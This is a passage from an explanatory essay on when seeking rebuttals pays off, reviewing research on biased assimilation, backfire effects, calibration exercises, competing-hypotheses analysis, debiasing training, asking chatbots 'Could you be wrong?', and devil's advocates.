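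If the bet won or lost $100, the search would be worth nothing. The reader would take the bet even after finding a rebuttal, because 53% is still better than even. So looking for rebuttals is most useful when a lot is at stake and a good rebuttal would change what the reader does.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who can get evidence for free before making a decision can expect to do at least as well by getting it as by ignoring it, and better if it might change the decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey anticipated Good's argument in an unpublished note, as did Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

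The proof compares a person who lacks the evidence, and so has to choose one act for every situation, with a person who has it and can choose the best act for each possible result. The second person can still choose the same act every time. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income. Giving each state the tax system that suits it best must do at least as well as giving every state the same one.

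The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities.
- Looking at it doesn't affect the events that decide whether an act succeeds.
- The person updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected value.
- The evidence tells the person exactly which of several non-overlapping possibilities is true.

The cost assumption almost never holds for readers, because studying critics takes time. This is one reason for limiting the norm to high confidence.

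The third assumption can fail too. A friend of the philosopher C. S. Peirce begged him not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. The friend said that Peirce was no expert in economics and might easily be deceived. Good's theorem implies that Peirce should read the newspaper if he has the time and can give each argument its proper weight. The friend's advice makes sense only if Peirce would judge the arguments poorly.

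Ahmed and Salow use an unmarked clock to challenge the last assumption. Its single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer can judge its position only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer becomes 67% confident that the number is even, when it is odd. Wherever the hand points, the observer ends up 67% confident of the wrong answer. An observer who can bet on odd or even, paying 60 cents to win a dollar, should refuse to look, because looking would always lead to a losing bet. Philosophers disagree about whether this correctly describes what a glance reveals. Ahmed and Salow say that if Good's theorem depends on the answer, it is less obvious than it seems.

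### Whether the rebuttal has to come first

Suppose a reader starts at even odds, the book's case has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the rebuttal has a ratio of 1/8. Reading the book first takes the reader from 50% to 90% and then down to 53%. Reading the rebuttal first takes the reader from 50% to 11% and then up to 53%. An ideal Bayesian ends up at the same confidence either way, because the ratios are multiplied. The order matters only if the reader has to act after reading one side.

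Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* adopts the principle that the order in which people acquire their evidence makes no difference to what it is reasonable for them to believe. If two equally reliable experts disagree, a person's conclusion shouldn't depend on which one they happened to consult first.

The order in which people see evidence does affect their judgments, though. In a 1998 experiment by Bergus and colleagues, medical professionals judged the probability of a disease from a laboratory test and a physical examination. Their final answers differed substantially depending on which they learned about first.

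One explanation is that people who already hold a view read the evidence differently. The best-known experiment on this is Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on capital punishment, half of them in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies, both invented, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. They read the result of a study first, and then its methods, some criticisms and the replies to those criticisms. They rated the studies, and how far their own views had changed, on scales from –8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the figures:

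| Average rating | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing the study that found deterrence was | 1.4 | –2.1 |
| How convincing the study that found no deterrence was | –1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in view after both studies (positive means towards capital punishment) | 1.5 | –1.7 |

Lord and colleagues called the pattern in the first two rows biased assimilation. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing, although everyone saw the same mixed evidence.

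After seeing only a study's result, both groups of students reported moving towards that result. Once they had also read the details, criticisms and replies, each group said that both studies, including the one that contradicted its view, had moved it further towards that view.

### Kelly's defence of uneven scrutiny

Kelly defends part of what the students did. They examined the study that opposed their view more closely than the one that supported it, and most of their criticisms were fair.

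Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, who is sure that human souls are not immortal, and Socrates, who argues that they are. If Cebes replies that the argument must be flawed because its conclusion is false, he is using his belief to dismiss the evidence against it, which leads to what philosophers call the dogmatism paradox. But if his suspicion makes him study the argument until he notices that Socrates has used a word in two senses, he can reject the argument because of that ambiguity. This reason is as good as it would be if someone who believed in immortal souls had found it.

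The same applies to looking for other explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter of capital punishment may immediately accept deterrence as the explanation. An opponent is more likely to look for another explanation, and should give the murder figures less weight if they find a plausible one. Kelly compares this to scientists, who spend more effort on results their theories can't explain than on results they can.

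Two people who read the same studies in a different order may reasonably end up with different beliefs, because the opinions they formed from the first studies led them to notice different flaws and alternatives later. Kelly argues that the order in which someone gets evidence still doesn't affect what it is reasonable for them to believe, because the flaws and alternatives they know about are part of their evidence too.

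Lord and colleagues went further than Kelly and thought that people with well-supported views could reasonably give more credit to studies that agreed with them. Kelly objects that this would make the order of the evidence matter again, since whichever side a person heard first would get extra credit from then on. A Bayesian can still take a surprising result as a sign that a study was badly done, as long as they are equally willing to downgrade earlier studies if later ones contradict them.

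Kelly's defence covers people who don't know that they scrutinise evidence unevenly. Those who do know should be less confident in the beliefs that their uneven scrutiny has favoured. The motorcyclist's lawyers checked only the hostile witnesses, so they should assume that about two of the five friendly accounts would also fail if checked, which would bring the odds back to even.

Few people can make such a neat correction, because they rarely know how many flaws they would have found in the evidence for their own side. Reading both sides before taking one is easier, and it protected some of the students in the motorcycle case. This is a better reason to seek rebuttals early than any mathematical one.

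### Whether opposing evidence backfires

If the students' reports were accurate, looking at the critics might leave a reader more entrenched than never looking at them. Later experiments suggest this is uncommon.

Guess and Coppock point out that every student in the original experiment saw the same mixture of evidence. Without a group that saw something else, nobody could tell what the evidence had done. They ran three experiments in which chance decided what each person saw. The first gave 2,122 Americans a graph linking strict gun laws to less gun crime, a graph linking them to more, or no graph. The second showed 1,169 people videos for or against raising the minimum wage. The third gave 686 people different combinations of studies based on the ones from 1979. (The last two totals follow the paper's published *Errata*.)

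They estimated 24 effects, for people who started on each side of each question. In 23 of them, people moved in the direction of the information, although many effects were too small to distinguish from zero. People who already favoured a higher minimum wage lowered the figure they wanted by $1.70 if they saw two videos against an increase instead of one on each side. In the third experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment responded almost equally. On a seven-point scale, both groups were about one point more inclined to believe in deterrence if they read two studies supporting it than if they read two against it.

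Guess and Coppock also repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 of these people and got the same pattern. Supporters said the mixed evidence had made them more supportive, and opponents said it had made them more opposed. So the original result is repeatable, but it seems to come largely from asking people how their views have changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no repetition that measured people's views before and after has found the two sides moving apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found strong biased assimilation in four studies, with polarisation in the changes people reported. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

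People can therefore think poorly of a study that challenges their view and still move towards its conclusion. Guess and Coppock measured the direction of the change but had no correct answer to compare it with, so we can't tell whether people moved far enough. A few people could also have become more entrenched without this showing in the averages. The participants read quietly by themselves, so the results may not apply to people in a heated argument, or to people who would never choose to read the other side.

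### When a weak opponent makes a case look stronger

Opposing arguments can also backfire because they are weak. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) reports four experiments in which people heard two sides of a dispute. A case that weakly supported its own side when judged separately often made people more confident in the other side. This was more likely when the first case was strong.

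McKenzie and colleagues suggest that listeners hold each case to a demanding standard because they expect it to be a biased summary of the evidence. A case that falls below the standard then counts against its own side. When a weak case was clearly unbiased, it moved listeners toward the side it supported.

This response can be rational. Suppose that after hearing the prosecution's case in a burglary trial, a juror is 80% confident that the defendant is guilty. Suppose also that 60% of innocent defendants have a strong alibi and 90% have a friend who will vouch for them, while 10% of guilty defendants have a strong alibi and two-thirds have such a friend. Within each group, defendants with an alibi are as likely to have such a friend as those without one. The defence lawyer uses the alibi if the defendant has one, and otherwise calls the friend.

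If a neutral investigator interviews the friend without having checked for an alibi, and the friend vouches for the defendant, the juror's confidence in guilt should drop from 80% to 75%. If the defence lawyer calls the friend to say the same thing, the juror's confidence should instead rise to 87%, because the lawyer would have used an alibi if there had been one.

The effect of the prosecution case's strength is harder to justify. What a juror should infer from a weak defence depends on what an innocent defendant could have produced. A stronger prosecution case should affect that inference only if it changes what an innocent defendant could produce, for example by naming an exact time that an innocent person could easily account for. Otherwise, the strong case may just make the defence look worse by comparison.

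Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, describe a similar effect in evidence that supports a claim. They imagine a village museum of photographs of animals that may live in a nearby forest. An animal with no photographs may be real but too dull for anyone to have looked for it. An animal with dozens of blurry photographs has plainly attracted interest, so the lack of a clear one suggests that it doesn't exist. Each extra blurry photograph can therefore make the animal less likely to be real.

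They prove that this can happen in science if journals publish only successful studies and some hypotheses attract far more interest than others. Stronger studies must also have been easy to do. A small survey that could cheaply have included thousands of people is more suspicious than a small study of an expensive surgical procedure.

The juror's inference depends on the defence lawyer having tried to win. If a lazy lawyer calls the friend without asking about an alibi, the friend's word is worth the same as it was from the neutral investigator, and the juror should be 75% confident of guilt. A juror who assumes the lawyer tried to win will go to 87%, which leaves the defendant worse off than if the lawyer had said nothing and the juror had ignored the silence.

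Anyone who can choose their opponent can exploit this. A television producer can invite an inarticulate critic to debate a polished guest, and an author can devote a chapter to the weakest published objections. The audience hears both sides and may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the critics have no better arguments. A weak opponent can be more misleading than none, because an audience that has heard only one side may suspect that something is missing.

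The trick may work better if the weak argument appears to have popular backing. The psychologist Richard Petty told Live Science that people who find flaws in a position most people hold may take this as a sign that their own thoughts are good. He was explaining why speakers with weak arguments shouldn't wait until after they've made them to mention that the majority agrees. Someone who wanted to discredit a position could argue for it weakly and then mention that most people hold it.

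In the search model, debating a weak opponent whom you chose yourself is a search with a very low chance of finding a rebuttal, even if one exists. The audience should therefore become barely more confident in your case, however thoroughly the opponent lost.

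## What writing down opposing reasons does to calibration

People can also look for rebuttals in their own memory by considering the opposite. This narrowed the gap between business students in the motorcycle case but left practising lawyers as confident as before. General-knowledge questions are a better test because researchers know the right answers and can ask enough questions to measure calibration.

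### Reasons for and against an answer

The best-known experiments are in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Earlier studies had found that people were right about 75% of the time when they were 90% sure of an answer, and about 80% of the time when they claimed to be certain. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people settle on an answer and then think mostly of reasons that support it.

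In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions they simply chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For another ten they first filled in a table with four cells. A volunteer might have written:

| | Ancient India | Ancient Rome |
|---|---|---|
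| Reasons for | The name sounds vaguely Indian | I remember a painting of Romans carrying off Sabine women |
| Reasons against | I've never seen the name in anything about India | I couldn't find them on a map of Italy |

Participants rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7 before choosing an answer and giving a probability. Each question took about three minutes.

The volunteers showed the usual overconfidence without the table, but with it they were overconfident mainly about answers they rated at 90% confidence or more. *Known Unknowns*, by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, reports that they also got more answers right with the table (69.7%) than without it (62.9%).

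Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, but this practice does not seem to have helped. In the second experiment, volunteers answered 30 ordinary questions in a row and their calibration did not improve as they went along.

The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. Its 200 volunteers chose an answer, wrote down either one reason or two, and then stated their confidence. Koriat and colleagues later added a group of 44 who wrote one reason for each answer before choosing:

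| What the volunteers wrote | Number of volunteers | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| One reason supporting their answer | 66 | None |
| One reason contradicting their answer | 66 | Improved |
| One of each, after choosing | 68 | Slightly better, but possibly by chance |
| One reason for each answer, before choosing | 44 | None |

Writing supporting reasons probably had no effect because people were already thinking of them. The lack of effect also suggests that extra effort alone doesn't improve calibration. Contradicting reasons were harder to find, and the researchers left out 11 volunteers who had mostly written supporting ones. The improvement was still significant with those people included.

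It is less clear why writing one reason of each kind didn't help. When volunteers wrote both, the contradicting reason often just qualified the supporting one or cast some doubt on it, whereas volunteers who wrote only a contradicting reason had to find a separate objection. The researchers used the 44 extra volunteers to test whether choosing an answer first was the problem, but some of them may have chosen silently before writing. The researchers also compared each group's answers with its own answers to ordinary questions, not with the other groups' answers, so the advantage of writing only a contradicting reason may be smaller than it appears in the table.

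Koriat and colleagues then went back to the first experiment to see which reasons went with high confidence. They added up the strength ratings for each kind of reason and correlated the totals with confidence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Kind of reason | Correlation with confidence |
|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 0.56 |
| Against the rejected answer | 0.37 |
| For the rejected answer | 0.03 |
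| Against the chosen answer | 0.00 |

Volunteers' confidence was related to the supporting reasons but almost unrelated to the contradicting ones. A volunteer with a strong reason for Rome tended to be about equally confident whether or not the table also contained a strong reason for India.

These correlations may exaggerate how much people neglect contradicting reasons. People usually choose the answer with the stronger reasons, so a strong reason for the rejected answer tends to appear only when there is an even stronger one for the chosen answer. If strong reasons are much rarer than weak ones, the confidence of someone who weighed both sides equally could still show no correlation with the contradicting reasons.

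Writing down a contradicting reason improved calibration, which is odd if such reasons really had no influence on confidence. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the exercise makes people less confident in general, but that people still use their supporting reasons to decide which answers they are surest of. A general drop in confidence improves calibration in people who are overconfident, but would worsen it in anyone who was already well calibrated.

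### A mixed record

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), two of whom had worked on the 1979 capital punishment experiment, tested a different version of the technique in *Considering the opposite*. They had people ask themselves, as they judged a study, whether they would have judged it the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. This reduced their tendency to discount evidence against their view, and it worked better than telling them to be fair and unbiased. The question counters uneven scrutiny by making people apply the same standard to both sides. A second experiment found a similar benefit when people were testing their impressions of someone's personality.

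In 1985 Stephen Hoch studied business students' predictions about their own job searches. Listing reasons why an outcome might not happen made the predictions more accurate, while listing reasons why it might happen had no effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer also found a benefit for experts when they studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

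Other attempts to reduce overconfidence by asking for contradicting reasons failed. Baruch Fischhoff, who had worked on the original experiments, and Donald MacGregor tested the method on forecasts of future events in *Subjective confidence in forecasts* (1982) and found no reduction.

Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz thought listing objections could backfire. People judge how many objections there are partly by how easily they can think of them. Someone who quickly lists the two objections they were asked for may become less confident, but someone who is asked for ten and runs out after four may take the difficulty as a sign that they were right.

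But most people would struggle to list ten objections to almost anything, true or false, so the struggle is little evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Asking for one or two is safer. Volunteers in Koriat and colleagues' study found it difficult to give even one contradicting reason, and their calibration still improved.

Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that students who listed reasons why they might do badly in an exam overcame their overconfidence and their tendency to underestimate how long tasks take. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and found neither benefit. Their study was a conference poster rather than a full paper, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to rely on the exam result alone.

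### Listing what one doesn't know

Someone can also become less confident by noticing that they are missing information, even if they can't think of an objection. Participants in Brenner and colleagues' experiment did something like this when they had to say how strong the unseen side's arguments would be.

Walters and colleagues first looked at whether people who think about missing information are less overconfident. They had 134 students answer questions, give reasons for their confidence, and rate how much each reason concerned something unknown. Students who gave more reasons about unknowns were less confident and less overconfident. But this may be only because people who already feel unsure mention what they don't know, so the researchers then ran two experiments.

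In the first, 254 people answered eight questions with four possible answers each. Some wrote two reasons in favour of answers they had rejected. Others wrote down two things they didn't know that would help them decide, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is" in a question about car engines. The rest wrote nothing.

| | Average confidence | Answers correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
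| Reasons for a rejected answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Missing facts | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

Both exercises seemed to reduce overconfidence, though the reduction was only marginally significant among people who wrote reasons for a rejected answer. These people got more answers right than people who wrote nothing, but were no less confident. People who listed missing facts became less confident, and the small rise in their accuracy could have been chance.

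For example, suppose someone is 80% sure that Chile has more people than Peru, when in fact Peru has more. If they look for a reason in favour of Peru, they may remember that Lima is one of the largest cities in South America and switch to Peru, with 70% confidence. If they list missing facts instead, they may write "I don't know how many people live in Lima", stay with Chile, and drop to 60%. Their Brier score on this question would be 0.64 if they wrote nothing, 0.36 if they listed the missing fact, and 0.09 if they switched to Peru.

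A missing fact doesn't favour either answer until somebody looks it up, so it gives a person no reason to switch. It only moves their confidence towards that of a guess, which is 50% when there are two possible answers. A reason for the other answer can also make them switch, and if the new answer is right, they can reasonably stay confident.

In the second experiment, 250 people answered ten questions normally and then ten with one of the two exercises:

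| | Average confidence | Answers correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before listing missing facts | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 points |
| While listing missing facts | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 points |
| Before giving reasons for the other answer | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 points |
| While giving reasons for the other answer | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 points |

Looking for opposing reasons didn't improve accuracy this time, so that benefit is not dependable. Walters and colleagues describe listing missing facts as the more effective exercise. It did lower confidence more, but the difference in overconfidence between the two exercises was not statistically significant in either experiment.

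Listing missing facts seemed to lower confidence mainly where people had too much of it. On subjects where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, it cut their overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On subjects where they were normally well calibrated or underconfident, such as life expectancy in different countries, it made no significant difference. The evidence that the effect differed between the two kinds of subject was borderline. If the difference is real, the exercise doesn't just lower confidence equally on every subject.

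People can list only the missing facts that they know to be relevant. An analyst who forgot to ask whether a country has enriched uranium may think of it when asked what is missing, but one who doesn't know that enriched uranium matters for nuclear weapons won't. Similarly, a newcomer to Bronze Age chronology may not know that radiocarbon dates could settle the question.

### The matrix that intelligence analysts use

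Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate way of making people consider alternatives, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer developed. Analysts draw a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Working row by row, they rate how well each item fits each explanation, from –2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent. They set aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well. Then they add up only the negative ratings and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

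After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this sort. ACH became one of the best known, although hardly anyone had tested it.

Rating each item against every explanation is a good idea, since it makes analysts consider both halves of the likelihood ratio. Ignoring the positive ratings is harder to defend. Suppose analysts want to know why a ship changed course:

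| Evidence | Engine trouble | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| The sea was rough | +2 | 0 |
| The engine was overdue for repair | +2 | 0 |
| The crew had reported strange noises | +2 | 0 |
| The ship slowed before it turned | +2 | 0 |
| The ship's tracking signal went off | –2 | +2 |
| Total of negative ratings | –2 | 0 |

ACH favours smuggling. But suppose a rating of +2 means that an item of evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the explanation was true, 0 means 50%, and –2 means 20%. If the five items are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is about 1.6 in favour of engine trouble. Starting from even odds, the analysts should be 62% sure that the explanation is engine trouble.

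Counting only negative evidence works for universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan can refute. But analysts mostly deal with particular events, where a single conflicting fact rarely rules out an explanation.

#### Tests of the method

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a loading accident, static electricity, and sabotage by a crew member. Half the participants learned and used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The evidence came in four rounds, and after each one everyone said how likely each cause was.

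Participants gave more weight to new evidence when it supported the cause they already favoured. In only 14 of 984 ratings did they mistake supporting evidence for opposing evidence or the reverse. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did not significantly reduce this bias overall. Among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation between their earlier confidence and their later ratings was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among experienced analysts, ACH made no detectable difference.

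The result for beginners is weaker than it looks, because it compares seven people with five and the statistical test treated nine results from each person as if they were independent. Also, the people using ACH rated the evidence as they read it, while the others rated it all at the end.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a larger test with 50 British analysts, half of them randomly chosen for ACH training. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, twelve facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The right answer under Bayes' rule was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

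Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. The trained group paid more attention to which facts distinguished one tribe from another. But only 12% took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 52% of the untrained group, and ACH has no step for this. Most of the trained analysts also disregarded the instruction to count only negative evidence, and they may have been right to do so.

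The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. Adjusting everyone's figures arithmetically to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, which was more than the training achieved.

Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help with such a tidy problem, it is unlikely to help with real ones, where the evidence is incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading. This may be too pessimistic, because the analysts already had a list of the four tribes, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. It mainly tested whether ACH helps people weigh evidence that somebody else has gathered, and found that it did not.

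### Whether training carries over to other decisions

In all of these experiments, participants used a technique because someone had just told them to. It would be more useful if people could learn to look for opposing reasons unprompted.

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of such training, with 10,941 participants. They combined results from 41 of the trials and estimated that training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.39. With an effect of 0.26, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students.

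That estimate may be too high, since every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods and some signs suggested that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. The trials also covered many cognitive biases besides overconfidence and mostly tested students on the kinds of task the training had targeted. Swaryandini and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the benefits extend to decisions outside the classroom.

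*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) came closer to answering this. Business students in Paris spent about 90 minutes playing a detective game that taught them to look for evidence against their hunches. Before or after the game, they worked on a business case in one of their ordinary courses, without being told that the two were connected.

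The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day, when its engine might fail. The potential winnings made racing look attractive, but students who compared two separate graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

Of the 108 students who had not yet had the training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The paper describes the trained students as 29% less likely to choose racing, but the difference is 13 percentage points, a relative drop of about 19%. The effect was no weaker among students who had played the game at least six weeks earlier.

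The students had chosen their own training sessions, so the groups were not random. Those who trained first also did better on a short test of careful thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and for grades, and compared students who had trained within a few days before the case with those who trained within a few days after it. The difference remained each time, which makes it less likely that it arose simply because better students trained earlier.

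Withdrawing happened to be the right decision, so the game could also have helped by making students more cautious. The game did make them less confident, but this did not seem to explain their choices. Researchers could separate caution from better judgment by adding a second case in which the evidence favours taking the risk.

The trained students' written explanations contained fewer arguments for racing than the untrained students' did (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. So the game may have led people to gather less support for their first idea, without making them much better at finding objections. Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

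### Asking language models whether they could be wrong

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tried the technique on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models contain much information that does not appear in any particular answer, including criticism of popular ideas. Hills suggested that following up with "Could you be wrong?" might bring some of it out, much as asking people for objections makes them use knowledge they had overlooked.

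Hills gave three examples, using the version of ChatGPT available in July 2025:

- It had to match words with the names Sara and John, and gave Sara all the words about home and John all the words about work. After the follow-up, it pointed out that it had relied on gender stereotypes.
- It answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of an organ that doesn't exist. After the follow-up, it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional.
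- It described the theory that people struggle to choose when they have too many options, without mentioning the evidence against it. After the follow-up, it added that some studies had failed to find strong effects.

Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and saw comparable answers from three other companies' models.

All three examples started with an answer that Hills had reason to think was flawed. In each one, ChatGPT's reply to the follow-up began by agreeing that it could be wrong. If it would also agree after a correct answer, the user learns almost nothing from the agreement. Suppose a model agrees that it could be wrong after 95% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. A user who was 80% sure of an answer should then drop only to 79% when the model agrees.

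The specific objections may still be useful, since a user who learns that experiments on choice have disagreed can look them up. But Hills did not measure whether the follow-up made the models' answers more accurate or their confidence better calibrated. That would require asking the same follow-up question after many right and wrong answers and counting how often the model changed each kind. Newer models have since replaced the ones Hills used and might respond differently.

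### Whether poor calibration shows that people are irrational

Dorst (2021) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that poor calibration does not prove that people are more confident than their evidence justifies, though researchers often treat it as proof. The objection is that calibration studies compare confidence with the truth, not with the evidence people had. If a geography teacher hands out an outdated textbook, the whole class may be confident and wrong about many capitals. The students would be badly calibrated, even though they were not irrational to trust the book.

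Dorst also shows that a perfectly rational person will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose Bianca can tell from a coin's markings exactly how likely it is to land heads. Her coins range from fair ones to ones that always land heads. She always predicts heads, with confidence equal to the coin's true chance of landing heads. Over many tosses, she is right 75% of the time and is perfectly calibrated.

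Bianca was right 60% of the time in certain sets of tosses. Some of these sets contained more of the nearly fair coins, which she could see and allow for. In others, the coins landed tails unusually often, which she could not have foreseen. In Dorst's simulations, her average confidence in these sets was 72.7%, so she looked overconfident by almost 13 points. In sets where she was right 90% of the time, her average confidence was only 77%.

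Psychologists find the same pattern in people, and many have taken it as a sign of irrationality. Dorst asked 200 Americans which of two large US cities had more people, and divided the questions by how many people got them right:

| | Average confidence | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy questions | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All questions | 79.8% | 68.0% |

Bad luck like Bianca's can't explain all of this. Across nearly 4,000 answers, independent luck would almost never produce the 12-point gap in the last row. Dorst's simulations came close to the results only after he added large random errors in people's confidence, or assumed that some people's information about cities was misleading across many questions at once. He thought of the second explanation after seeing the data, so its good fit is weak evidence for it. The people in the study may have been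 misled by what they knew, or overconfident, or both.

Despite his objection, Dorst recommends using calibration to improve future judgments rather than to criticise past ones. If people who feel 90% sure are right 75% of the time, someone who feels 90% sure about a similar question should lower their confidence, even if the feeling was reasonable.

The experiments on opposing reasons also hold up fairly well against the objection. Koriat and colleagues used question sets of matched difficulty, so differences in difficulty can't explain why calibration improved when volunteers filled in the table. Walters and colleagues sorted topics by whether people were overconfident about them, using one half of the data to sort and the other to measure, which guards against mistaking bad luck for overconfidence.

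These experiments also give some evidence that people fail to use what they know. Volunteers who filled in the table got more answers right without receiving any new information, so they must already have known something relevant that they would otherwise have overlooked. Dorst could reply that it is reasonable not to spend three minutes on a trivia question, but that defense is weaker when the decision is important.

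The students with the outdated textbook would gain much less from the exercise. They could list every objection they could think of and still be wrong, because everything they remember about the capitals comes from the same book.

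## Rebuttals from real opponents compared with objections one invents

The students with the outdated textbook need to hear from someone who has read a different book. A classmate with a newer edition could quickly correct several capital cities.

Opponents often know facts that a believer doesn't. They also want to win, so they look for the weakest step in the believer's argument, which the believer may prefer not to notice. They can also respond to the believer's replies. People who invent an objection to their own view tend to stop once they have a reply to it, even if a critic could easily show that the reply fails.

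Adversarial reading means reading the best case against a view, written by someone who rejects it. The reader gets the critic's facts and benefits from the critic's motive to find flaws, but gets fewer answers to their own replies, because an author can address only the replies they expected.

Missing facts limit what people can learn by searching their own memory for rebuttals. In the earlier search example, 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones had a rebuttal that seemed decisive. Suppose that half of those rebuttals depend on facts the reader has never come across. The reader can then find at most half of them. A reader who finds that many would still think of nothing for 60% of false claims and 95% of true ones, so finding nothing should raise the reader's confidence only from 90% to about 93%. A critic who finds nine out of ten rebuttals would come up with nothing for only 28% of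 false claims and 91% of true ones. If the reader asks such a critic instead and gets no rebuttal, confidence should rise from 90% to about 97%.

When everyone in a group agrees, its members may never learn what the others know. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which no member had enough information to identify the best of four candidates. In a simpler version with two candidates, every member might know the same four good points about Ann, while each knows two good points about Ben that the others don't. All three would prefer Ann, by four points to two, although together they know six good points about Ben. In the experiment, groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate, while groups that began with a disagreement did better.

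### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A group that agrees can appoint someone to disagree. From 1587 the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. It abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who really thought she was a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

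The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an appointed critic works as well as a sincere one in a 1998 experiment, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). People sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much to pay the victim in a personal injury case. Everyone favoured less than $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from other members were scripted. In some groups, one member seemed to argue for a much larger sum out of conviction, while in others that member used the same words but had apparently agreed to play devil's advocate.

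Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the first advocate privately agreed with the majority and that the second believed what she was arguing, but did not know what the third believed. All four again argued from the same script. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones, while none of the devil's advocates made a significant difference.

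When a dissenter is sincere, the group learns that somebody has looked at the same case and reached the opposite conclusion. That is extra evidence, and a reasonable ground for taking the dissenter's arguments more seriously. But it can't explain the whole result, because the group also knew that one of the devil's advocates believed her arguments. Nemeth suspects that people respond differently to anyone playing a part, since they can't hope to change that person's mind.

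Neither experiment measured whether people became more accurate. The injury case had no right answer, and listing more solutions doesn't always lead to a better decision. Nemeth thinks dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, and says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a single challenger can free people from the pressure of a unanimous majority. That may be true, but a dissenter who is wrong could also persuade some of those people.

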